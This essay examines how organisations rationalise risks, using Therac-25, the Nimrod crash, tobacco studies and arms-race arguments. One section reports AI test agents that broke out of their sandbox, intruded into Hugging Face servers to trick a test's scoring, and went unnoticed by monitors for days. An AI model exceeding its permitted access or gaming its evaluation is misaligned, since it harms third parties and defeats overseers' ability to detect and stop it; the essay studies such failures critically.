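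The choice also determines who gains from doubt. If tobacco companies had needed to prove that cigarettes were safe, a lasting controversy would have kept their product off the market. But under that rule, a competitor could block a harmless product by manufacturing doubt about its safety.

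## Appeals to common sense

Tobacco companies spent decades arguing about the evidence. A decision-maker who calls a danger absurd can skip that argument altogether:

1. The danger sounds absurd to sensible people.
2. What sounds absurd to sensible people is usually false.
3. So decision-makers can set the danger aside without estimating it.

The first premise is often true, but it may not mean much, because people learn from one another what to find absurd. The agreement of ten colleagues may be little better evidence than the opinion of one. In some organisations, anyone who takes a strange warning seriously is no longer considered sensible, so the premise can't be false.

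The second premise, that claims which sound absurd are usually false, is plausible in general but weaker for new technology, where many true claims would have sounded absurd ten years earlier. A developer that expects its AI models to do the work of whole research teams can't reject a danger just because it sounds like science fiction, since the benefit it expects sounds like science fiction too.

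Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a chemist warns that a cleaning fluid could react with the lining of the chemical plant's tank, and the committee laughs. If she is right, there is a 50% chance of an accident costing $1 billion. A $100,000 test would show whether she is right, and switching to another fluid would cost almost nothing. Even if the committee's common sense is correct about 99 of every 100 such warnings, it is a bad reason to skip the test, which prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $5 million. The test stops being worth the money only if fewer than one warning in 5,000 is right.

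### Common sense as evidence

However, a thousand tests like the chemist's would cost $100 million, ten times what the plant is worth, so the committee has to dismiss most far-fetched dangers without testing them.

Some philosophers have also treated common sense as evidence. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that people can't help trusting their senses and memory, and that no philosopher has given them a good enough reason to stop. He thought that denials of such basic principles strike people as absurd as well as false, and that our sense of ridicule helps us reject them. In 1939 the English philosopher G. E. Moore held up his two hands as proof that external objects exist, and he was more certain that he had hands than he was of any premise in an argument against their existence.

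When a calculation implies that a machine will produce more energy than it uses, engineers reason like Moore and assume the calculation is wrong before they find the mistake. A committee may reasonably do the same with a long chain of speculation that ends in a bizarre disaster.

However, Reid and Moore were defending beliefs that everybody relies on all the time, and the belief that a new machine can't hurt anyone is not one of them. Someone who honestly appeals to common sense can usually name a well-established fact that the claimed danger contradicts, such as the conservation of energy. If the committee can say only that the chemist's warning sounds silly, it has given no evidence about the tank.

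### When intuition is reliable

In 2009 two psychologists with very different views of intuition tried to work out when it deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how it goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure. As Kahneman and Klein explain in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they expected to disagree and mostly didn't. They settled on two conditions:

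- The surroundings must be regular enough to contain reliable signs of what is happening or about to happen.
- The person must have had the chance to learn those signs, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them found that they were responding to real signs, including some not yet in the medical literature. By contrast, experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, because the events were too complex to predict.

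An expert can also meet the conditions for one task but not another. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Firefighters who know how ordinary buildings burn may misjudge a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding, because they have had no chance to learn how such a building behaves.

Confidence doesn't show which intuitions are good. Kahneman and Klein found that people have no inner signal that separates a skilled judgement from a lucky guess, and that flimsy information can make them very confident if it is consistent.

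Rare hazards and new ones both fail the second condition. Suppose an inspector approves 20 plants a year for 30 years, each time dismissing a danger that destroys one plant in 1,000. There is a 55% chance that it will destroy none of her 600 plants, so she would probably retire thinking her instinct had always been right.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he gave them the disease, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

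These conditions count against some gut feelings about safety more than others. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise that a situation is unusual as a mark of expertise. An engineer who feels uneasy about a valve may have noticed a break in a familiar pattern. If she feels that an explosion is impossible, she probably has no experience of explosions to support that feeling. Her colleagues therefore have more reason to act on her unease than on her reassurance.

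### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Its maker, the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had left out many of the hardware safety devices that earlier machines had and relied on software instead. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, AECL excluded software errors from its 1983 safety analysis. The company assumed that extensive testing had reduced them and noted that programs don't wear out. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification for the figure.

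In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped red mark on her hip after treatment. Hospital staff looked for a cause and even X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires didn't match the stripes. In February 1986 AECL replied to the hospital's questions in a letter, saying that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the damage. AECL gave two pages of technical reasons and claimed that there had apparently been no similar injuries, according to Leveson and Turner (1993) in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. Yet five months before sending the letter, AECL had modified the Yakima machine in response to an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario.

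AECL had said that the modification improved safety by a factor of at least 100,000. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff did not believe the machine could have malfunctioned after such an improvement. They recorded the cause of the injury as unknown.

In March a man in Tyler, Texas, felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back during treatment. His doctors had prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000, but the Therac-25 displayed an underdose because its detectors couldn't measure such an intense beam. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and couldn't reproduce the fault, and one reportedly said that it could not overdose a patient.

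The hospital started using the machine again on 7 April, and four days later it gave another man an overdose. Both men died of their injuries. This time the hospital's physicist stopped all treatment and worked with the operator until they could produce the fault at will. AECL's engineers still couldn't reproduce it until he told them how.

AECL had some reason for confidence, because the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it hurt anyone. But that experience had taught its engineers about ordinary faults, and they had no practice with this one. The false underdose reading was as misleading as the doctor's typhoid cases.

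AECL gave technical reasons for its denial, so the denial didn't rest on common sense alone. Common sense seems to have mattered earlier, when the company decided what to analyse. Leveson describes a widespread feeling among people outside the software profession that software will not or cannot fail. Anyone who shared that feeling would have seen little point in analysing the software. No official body investigated the accidents, and the surviving evidence, largely from lawsuits and regulators' files, can't show whether AECL's staff were rationalising or honestly mistaken.

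### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a hot-air duct had ignited escaped fuel, and that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

A safety case is supposed to stop people from dismissing a danger unexamined, because those who write it have to identify each hazard and show how they have dealt with it. BAE Systems, a defence company, and a Ministry of Defence project team produced the safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. It cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the review in the London Review of Books.

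Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so drawing up its safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire risk from the duct was among them. The ministry's team later rated that risk "tolerable". QinetiQ approved BAE's work without having read any of its reports.

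Nobody had to argue that a fire was impossible, because people rarely check the proof of something they already believe, and each organisation here could assume that another had checked.

Much of the 30-year record also came from before the Nimrod got its permanent air-to-air refuelling system, in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, and the aircraft had been flying with the permanent system for only about 12 years when work on the safety case began.

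Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately didn't tell its customer how many hazards it had left open, which is closer to deception than rationalisation. He also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, but rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety".

He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", which at least suggests looking for risks. An author who already believes that an aircraft is safe can take "safety case" to mean that the job is to write this down.

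### "Someone would notice and switch it off"

To stop a dangerous AI system by switching it off, someone has to see the problem, understand it, decide to act and have a switch that works, all before the harm is done. A common reason for not worrying about advanced AI is that someone would notice the danger and switch the system off. This sounds like common sense because people can switch off most machines when they go wrong.

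In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but many copies, working as agents, got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone.

The table combines the timelines in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

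| Date | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent communicating without permission, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the communication or its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | Staff repaired the system and resumed testing |
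| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Another alert | Staff began stopping the tests, traced the attack to OpenAI's models and announced it |

OpenAI's staff noticed something three times before the break-in, but didn't understand how serious it was. They connected the attack to their own models nine days after it began. By then, Hugging Face's security team had detected the intruders and stopped them on its own systems, but it couldn't switch off the models.

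OpenAI had a monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, although it checked this after learning what to look for.

The incident shows that developers can't be relied on to notice in time. It doesn't show that a dangerous model would usually escape notice, or that one could resist being switched off. OpenAI doesn't report any test that its staff tried to stop and couldn't. The damage seems to have been limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data, but Forlini reports that their main aim was to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring system. A model that wanted to cause a catastrophe might do far more harm in nine days, or might hide better, and this case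 provides little evidence about either.

Developers sometimes do notice and act. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* describes another OpenAI model that published its test results online against instructions. OpenAI stopped using the model internally until it had improved the safeguards.

Developers hear only about cases like that. A developer that misses an escape gets no feedback and may become more confident that it would notice one. Anthropic found its own models' cyberattacks, which dated back to April, only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, developers' confidence that they would notice an escape deserves little trust unless they regularly search for escapes they have missed.

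Some people still found the danger absurd after the attack. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, collects replies from social media. One person called the attack a marketing pitch. Others said that a model has no intentions, or that it had merely learned from stories about hackers. The marketing theory is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face announcing the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. The other two replies could be true, but the attack would still be real, and a company with intruders on its servers has the same problem whether or not the software meant to break in.

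The Center for AI Safety reports that a bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to shut down their models. This ability would help only if someone decided to use it. In June, OpenAI staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under a rule OpenAI has since introduced for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

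## Presenting harm as benefit

A decision-maker who softens a danger, denies it or dismisses it as absurd makes the possible loss look smaller. She can also accept the engineers' figures and argue that something good comes with the danger, or even from it. Suppose the manager of the chemical plant makes four such claims:

- *The benefits outweigh the harm.* The plant's jobs and profits are worth more than the expected damage.
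- *A higher purpose requires it.* The country needs a secure supply of the chemical.
- *The alternative is worse.* Without the new plant, an older and leakier one will stay open.
- *The harm is itself useful.* A small leak would teach the town how to respond to a big one.

These arguments change the expected-loss comparison in different ways, though people often treat them as one. Jobs and profits count towards the benefit, B, and anyone can ask how the manager estimated them. National need usually has no number attached, so she can weigh it against a loss of any size. Pointing to the older plant changes the baseline, because the committee now compares the new plant with a leaky one instead of with no plant. Calling the leak useful counts part of the loss, L, as benefit, which makes L smaller and B larger.

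Each claim can be made honestly. Vaccines occasionally cause serious reactions, but they prevent far more illness. Fire chiefs send crews into burning buildings to rescue people, and surgeons amputate a leg when the patient would otherwise die. Foresters deliberately burn undergrowth, and the fire itself is beneficial because it leaves less fuel for the next wildfire.

### Bandura's eight mechanisms

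In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, Bandura (1999) describes eight mechanisms of moral disengagement that can switch off self-censure by changing how people see an act, their own part in it, its effects or its victims. The table adds examples from the plant manager and the claim each one supports most directly.

| Mechanism | The plant manager's version | Claim it supports |
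|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | We are protecting the nation's supply | A higher purpose requires it |
| Euphemistic labelling | A leak would be a live training exercise | The harm is itself useful |
| Advantageous comparison | The old plant leaked every year | The alternative is worse |
| Displacement of responsibility | The ministry decided that the country needs this | A higher purpose requires it |
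| Diffusion of responsibility | Six departments agreed the cost-benefit figures | The benefits outweigh the harm |
| Disregarding or distorting the consequences | The fumes only make people cough | The benefits outweigh the harm |
| Dehumanisation | Only vagrants sleep near the fence | The benefits outweigh the harm |
| Attribution of blame | People who ignore the siren will learn to listen | The harm is itself useful |

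Moral justification, euphemism and comparison all change how people see the act, and Bandura considers these three together the most powerful set of mechanisms. Like the other mechanisms, they remove guilt, but a person who believes that harm serves a good cause can also take pride in causing it. A manager who regrets the risk of a leak may welcome a cheap way to reduce it, but if she thinks she is securing the nation's supplies, she may see the same measure as an obstacle.

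Bandura wrote mostly about war, terrorism and other violence. He argues that people who justify violence by its results first judge the peaceful options ineffective and stop considering them, then calculate that their own violence will prevent more suffering than it causes. He calls such calculations "quite slippery", because the future is uncertain and people who prefer violence tend to see more serious threats. In a safety file, it is easy to miss the first step, dismissing the alternatives. If the manager rejected a less toxic solvent before the analysis began, the plant can be the wrong choice even if her arithmetic is correct.

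The evidence for eight separate mechanisms is weaker than the list suggests. For *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (1996), Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues asked 799 pupils near Rome, aged 10 to 15, to agree or disagree with 32 excuses, four for each mechanism. The answers formed a single factor rather than eight, and that factor accounted for 16% of the variation. Pupils who accepted more of the excuses also tended to behave worse, and the excuses that seemed to matter most gave harm a worthy purpose or vilified the victim. But the researchers collected all the measures within a few days, so some pupils may have started fights first and found the excuses afterwards.

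### The same justifications in four industries

White, Bandura and Bero (2009), in *Moral disengagement in the corporate world*, looked for these mechanisms in four industries that had damaged people's health: tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride (a gas used to make plastic) and industries whose dust causes the lung disease silicosis. They classified the contents of internal documents and public statements about the industries' research activities by type of disengagement. Each industry had used all but one of the types.

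So companies with very different products used similar justifications. The study can't show that these justifications distinguish harmful companies from harmless ones, because it covered only industries already known to be harmful. A bakery may also claim, correctly, that its product does people good and that its critics are mistaken.

Large archives also make such a result easier to get. If 1 in 200 innocent business documents contained a sentence that a coder would classify as advantageous comparison, a collection of 500 would have a 92% chance of containing at least one. The choice of documents could also have skewed the result, because two historians, David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, had collected the papers on lead, vinyl chloride and silica for their own research and may have kept the more revealing ones. A stricter test would mix in documents from harmless companies, black out the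 names and check whether the coders found fewer justifications in those documents.

As with the tobacco industry's memos, even a perfect coder couldn't tell from a document whether its author believed it.

### How praise makes a danger look smaller

Praising a product's benefits may also make it seem safer, even without any mention of safety. Risk and benefit are distinct, and if anything they should rise together, since people tend to ban whatever is both dangerous and useless. Yet people usually judge more beneficial things to be less risky. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, note that people tend to rate smoking and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines and X-rays as low in risk and high in benefit.

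Two members of the team, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic, had found in 1994 that this inverse relation depended on how people felt about an activity. Those who liked it tended to judge its risks as low and its benefits as high, and those who disliked it did the reverse. The team explains this by the *affect heuristic*, a mental short cut in which people base both judgements on one overall feeling about the activity.

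People might also have calculated their answers, for example by subtracting the benefits of X-rays from the risk and reporting what was left. To make this harder, the researchers gave about half of their 54 participants, psychology students in Western Australia, only 5.2 seconds for each rating. The students rated 23 activities and technologies. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between judged risk and judged benefit, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none. The average was −0.37 for students with the time limit and −0.12 for those without it. For chemical plants, the correlations were −0.62 and −0.10.

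In a second experiment, 213 students in Oregon read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student's texts covered only high risks, only low risks, only high benefits or only low benefits. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their rating of its risk from an average of 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text dealt only with risk.

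Many individual students did not follow this pattern. The texts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction in only half of all cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as the theory predicted 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time and otherwise stayed the same.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with a much larger sample of 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They replicated most of the result. Reading about high benefits lowered the average rating of risk by 0.62 points, and reading about high risks lowered the average rating of benefits by 1.01 points. But reading that a technology had few benefits did not make people think it riskier. The replication also did not establish whether feelings cause these effects. A reader who learns that nuclear plants rarely have accidents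 might instead reasonably infer that they are well run and therefore supply electricity reliably.

These participants were rating technologies in general, without engineering evidence. If a safety committee reacts in the same way, though, a single sales presentation can both raise its estimate of the benefits and lower its estimate of the expected loss. Suppose a presentation with no evidence about accidents persuades the committee that the chemical plant's benefits are worth $14 million instead of $10 million. The expected loss is $20 million, so the committee should still refuse. But if the members' enthusiasm also makes an accident feel less likely, and their estimate falls from 2% to 1.3%, the expected loss they calculate drops to $13 million and they approve the plant.

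### Early deaths as a saving

In 2000 the Czech branch of the tobacco company Philip Morris commissioned the consultants Arthur D. Little to study how smoking affected the state's finances. Their report, *Public Finance Balance of Smoking in the Czech Republic* (2000), concluded that the state had gained 5,815 million koruna from smoking in 1999, or about $146 million according to CBS News. The table gives the consultants' best estimates, which don't add up exactly because of rounding.

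| Item | Million koruna |
|---|---|
| Taxes and customs duties | +20,270 |
| Health care, pensions and housing saved through early deaths | +1,193 |
| Health care for smokers and people who breathed their smoke | −12,564 |
| Days off work | −1,667 |
| Income tax lost through early deaths | −1,367 |
| Fires | −49 |
| Balance | +5,815 |

The study in the second row caused a scandal in July 2001. CNN's *Morris study blasted* (2001) reported that anti-smoking groups had seized on it. *Tobacco company claims that smokers help the economy* (Kmietowicz, 2001), in the medical journal BMJ, attributed the whole gain to smokers' premature deaths.

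That was unfair to the consultants, who found that most of the money came from taxes and that the balance would be positive without the savings from early death. Listing the deaths among the "positive effects" made the study offensive and had almost no effect on its conclusion. The figures don't even show that the deaths helped the treasury. By the consultants' best estimates, early deaths saved the state 1,193 million koruna and cost it 1,367 million in lost income tax, a net loss of 174 million. Estimates of the lost tax ranged from nothing to 2,807 million, so the deaths could have produced a gain or a larger loss.

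The larger problem is that Arthur D. Little's sum counted only the state's losses from smokers' deaths, although its estimate of the savings assumed that smoking had killed 22,000 Czechs that year. If each death had counted as a loss of more than about 264,000 koruna, or roughly $6,600, the balance would have been negative. The taxes were not a gain for the country as a whole either, since they moved money from smokers to the treasury.

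The consultants acknowledged that they had excluded private costs and that nobody could judge from their results whether smoking was good or bad for society. The study could in principle have been an honest answer to a question about government budgets. But the consultants also described that question as important for tobacco tax and legislation, and a legislator who took the balance as a reason to leave cigarettes alone would have mistaken a benefit to the treasury for a benefit to the country.

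Even on public finances alone, the Philip Morris study may have been wrong. *Critique of the Philip Morris study of the cost of smoking* argues that correcting just one of the study's many errors turns the reported gain into a loss.

Philip Morris apologised at the end of July. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Philip Morris Apologizes for Smokers Report*, the company admitted to "terrible judgment as well as a complete and unacceptable disregard of basic human values" and said that nobody benefits from the diseases that smoking causes. Myers, who led an anti-smoking campaign group, called the apology damage control in *Philip Morris Apology is Empty Gesture Unless Accompanied by Real Change* (2001), and thought the company had intended the study to head off new tobacco controls. If so, the study looks like rationalisation or plain lobbying under Test A, since a cigarette maker would hardly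 have supported those controls if the balance had come out negative.

It's easier to treat deaths this way in a budget than when facing the people who are dying. Bandura (2002) notes in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* that people find it easier to harm others when they can't see the suffering and when it happens far away or much later. Smoking kills most of its victims decades after they start, and the consultants' table lists their deaths as 28 million koruna saved on housing for the elderly.

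### Could AI safety measures make things worse?

Some arguments that harm is useful deserve a serious answer. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, three philosophers, argue that measures to make AI safe may increase the danger. They compare AI development to a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't stop her from falling, but it will help her to climb higher first, so a kind onlooker should refuse. Their argument has four premises:

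1. *Certain failure.* A serious AI safety failure will happen. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. *Getting worse.* The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. *Comparison.* With safety measures, AI will be more powerful when it first fails.
4. *Common decency.* People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

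If all four are true, people shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments or locking a front door, because those precautions don't make the next failure bigger.

Safety might improve fast enough to make the first premise false. If the chance of a failure is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance that one ever happens is only about 19%. But if the yearly chance never drops below some fixed level, a failure will come eventually. Cappelen and colleagues expect such a floor, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and because control gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while destruction needs no precision. They may be right about the floor, but at 0.1% a year the average wait would be 1,000 years, and people could stop building more powerful systems before then.

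The second premise concerns only the first disaster. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, when only the village can be saved. Saving it raises the death toll of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000, but lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000. They reply that later AI disasters, unlike the terrorist's later attacks, are not certain, and that an early disaster might help to prevent them. It might, but only if people learn the right lesson from it. NASA changed the space shuttle after losing Challenger and still lost Columbia. Cappelen and colleagues also concede that some precautions reduce the damage as well as delaying it, like handles on the cliff that the climber can grab as she falls.

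The third premise compares safety measures to the chalk that helps a climber get higher, but some work more like a short rope that keeps her near the ground. Limiting how powerful a system may become, or refusing to let a developer train it, should make AI less powerful at its first failure. The comparison with chalk is more plausible for measures that reassure people. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, which will speed up the development of dangerous systems.

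Common decency here would mean withholding a safeguard and letting thousands of people die so that others face a smaller disaster, although the premise sounds hard to deny. Many people think it wrong to sacrifice some for others, even when doing so reduces the total harm. The philosophers accept that the premise may have exceptions, such as keeping a promise, but find it "a bit desperate" to rely on them. Their reply gets stronger as the stakes rise, because few people would still object if the alternative were human extinction.

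The second and third premises are therefore the weakest, because they hold for some safety measures and fail for others. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, and say that its consequences could include banning some kinds of AI research. Anyone who is sure that AI will fail should first try to stop it from becoming more powerful, so a developer who cited the argument to cut safety work while building ever more powerful models would be rationalising by ignoring part of it.

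### Three tests for a benefit claim

Three questions help to separate an honest benefit claim from a rationalisation. They are useful when a developer argues for releasing an AI model with strong hacking ability on the grounds that defenders can use it to fix flaws before attackers find them.

One test of a claimed benefit is whether it needs the dangerous part. The forester's does, because he needs fire to clear the undergrowth, but the Czech treasury could have taxed something less deadly. Defenders need some of a hacking model's dangerous abilities more than others. They have to find flaws, and they often have to demonstrate a working attack before a programmer will believe them. They have less need for a model that can move through a stranger's network and hide its tracks. That ability helps companies that hire people to test their systems by attacking them, but it adds little for someone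 who only wants to repair code. The developer could weaken that ability and measure how many fewer flaws the model then finds. If the number hardly changes, defence is a poor reason to leave the ability in.

*Is there a safer route to it?* The developer could run the model itself and send the flaws to the people who maintain the software. It could also give access only to defenders it has checked, and keep records of what they do. A risky route can pass the expected-loss comparison and still be worse than a safer one. Let B₁ and E₁ be the benefit and expected loss of the risky route, and B₂ and E₂ those of the safer one. The risky route is better only if

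B₁ − B₂ > E₁ − E₂

Suppose releasing the model to everyone would bring $30 million in benefits and an expected loss of $20 million, while checked access would bring $24 million in benefits and an expected loss of $4 million. General release passes the original test because its benefits exceed its expected loss. But it adds only $6 million in benefits for an extra $16 million in expected loss, so the developer should choose checked access.

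Bandura's account of violence suggests looking for bias in the early and often undocumented judgement that the safer option wouldn't work. That judgement can be correct, because a small hospital with one technician may never get through a developer's checks, even though a bank with a large security team will. A developer who makes this argument should be able to say how many such hospitals would use the model if they had it. Checked access also has limits, because it controls who can use the model but not what the model does. No malicious customer was involved when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face.

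*Do those who bear the risk receive the benefit?* Suppose the model finds 1,000 flaws in widely used software. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can try all 1,000. If the software's maintainers get it a month earlier and fix 900, attackers have only 100 left to use against anyone who installs the fixes promptly. A small hospital may still be running the old version, where all 1,000 flaws remain open, and the published fixes show attackers where to look. Its patients bear more risk than before and get almost none of the benefit. By Hansson's standard of fair exchange, the developer would owe those patients something before the model's general release, such as helping the hospital install the fixes.

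## If we do not, someone else will

The chemical plant's manager could defend it by pointing to the older, leakier plant that would otherwise stay open. Decision-makers more often point to a rival. The *replaceability argument* holds that proceeding is acceptable because others would cause the same harm anyway. It usually runs like this:

1. If we don't build it, someone else will.
2. Our restraint would therefore change nothing, or would hand the lead to someone worse.
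3. So we may build it.

In June 2025 Elon Musk, who had once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said he had dragged his feet until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He said he would rather be a participant than a spectator. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, quotes him as an example of how people in AI explain their part in a race they think could be lethal.

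### Would it really come anyway?

The first premise, that someone else will do it, is a forecast. A company that relies on it should be able to name a competitor with the money, staff and equipment to do it, and estimate how long that competitor would take. If the only capable rival needs three more years, refusing delays the danger by three years, and engineers could use that time to work on a safer design.

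The forecast that someone else will use a dangerous process can also come true because people believe it. Suppose three companies would each rather leave the process alone, but each expects the other two to use it. All three go ahead, and each can say afterwards that it was right about the others. A rule binding all three would have given each what it wanted. Someone who sincerely relies on the forecast has a reason to support such a rule, and lobbying against it would suggest that they are not sincere.

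### Glover's bandits

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the second premise in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch. They feel guilty, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from each of 100 bowls, which hold 100 beans each. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit thinks he has harmed nobody, but the villagers end up just as hungry as before.

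Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one whole lunch across the hundred villagers. A company that adds half a percentage point to a large existing risk has also made that risk larger, even if nobody could detect the change.

The bean example doesn't settle whether a bandit should refuse when another would take the same bean, since the villager loses it either way. Glover thought refusing might still make a difference through side effects, such as encouraging others to refuse. He also considered a stricter rule, taken from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world but not through me. People who follow this rule won't take part even if their refusal saves nobody. Glover doubted that the rule could be absolute, because it might require someone to refuse even when other people would suffer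 more as a result.

Sometimes the replacement really would be worse. The British philosopher Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, can take a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the work with more zeal. Williams thought that George might still reasonably refuse, because the calculation treats his deepest commitments as just one more thing to weigh. But George knows who would replace him and what that man is like, while companies that warn about "someone worse" often know much less about who would replace them.

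### The sum with a rival in it

Even if a rival is very likely to go ahead, that doesn't make it acceptable for the company to do so. The chemical process would bring benefits of $10 million and an expected loss of $20 million. Suppose there is room for only one plant and, if the company refused to build it, there would be a 90% chance that a rival would build an identical one. The table shows the expected outcomes for the public, in millions of dollars.

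| | Company refuses | Company builds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Expected benefit | 9 | 10 | 1 |

The company would add only 2 to the expected loss, but it would also add only 1 to the benefit, because customers would probably have bought the chemical from the rival. The company should still refuse to build. Decision-makers who choose to build have usually reduced the loss to 2 but left the benefit at 10.

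A more certain rival doesn't help. If r is the probability that someone else would build the plant, the company should build only if

(1 − r)B > (1 − r) × p × L

The factor 1 − r appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves the original comparison, unless r is exactly 1, in which case the public has nothing at stake. When r is 99%, the added loss is 0.2 and the added benefit is 0.1, so the choice matters less, but the loss is still larger than the benefit.

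The calculation is very different for the company's owners. As before, they would collect $8 million of the benefit and could lose at most $100 million in an accident, an expected loss of $2 million, so they expect to gain $6 million by building. If they refuse, they get nothing, and the rival has a 90% chance of making that $6 million instead. Only their own profit requires them to build, which can make "someone else will" feel like a good reason. The same applies to employees. If Anyone Builds It describes an AI researcher who thinks her work hardly changes the chance of disaster, while her salary and status depend entirely on that work. The site considers this too cynical to be the main explanation for what AI companies do.

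All of this assumes that the company's plant replaces the rival's. If both can operate, the company adds the full $20 million to the expected loss. AI models are often in the second situation, since one developer's release doesn't stop another's.

### When the rival is more dangerous

A real difference in safety can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a powerful new technology has a 15% chance of causing a disaster if a careful company develops it and a 30% chance if a careless rival does. If the careful company stays out, there is a 90% chance that the rival will develop it. These figures are invented, and the table leaves out the benefits to keep the comparison simple.

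| What happens | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| The careful company stays out | 27% |
| It gets there first, and the rival gives up | 15% |
| It joins a race with an even chance of winning, and only the winner's technology matters | 22.5% |
| The same race, but haste raises the two risks to 20% and 36% | 28% |
| Both develop the technology, with independent risks of 15% and 30% | 40.5% |

In the second row, the careful company almost halves the danger, and would be hard to blame for going ahead. But the advantage shrinks once the company might lose the race, and disappears once the race makes both sides hurry. The last row is the worst because the careful company has added its own risk to the rival's without preventing anything.

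A company that justifies its entry by saying it is safer than a rival has to show that its lead would change what the rival does. It also has to estimate how much its entry would speed up everyone else. Both are harder to judge than the quality of its safeguards, and the company has an obvious interest in answers that justify going ahead. Two companies may each sincerely believe that the other is half as safe, though at least one of them must be wrong.

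### Rotblat and the German bomb

Test A is whether people would have kept their conclusion without the justification they gave. Usually we can only guess, but the scientists building the atomic bomb lost their justification in late 1944.

Many of them had joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat wrote in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, that he had thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using such a weapon. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up their attempt, he asked to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The work continued even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The first test took place in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

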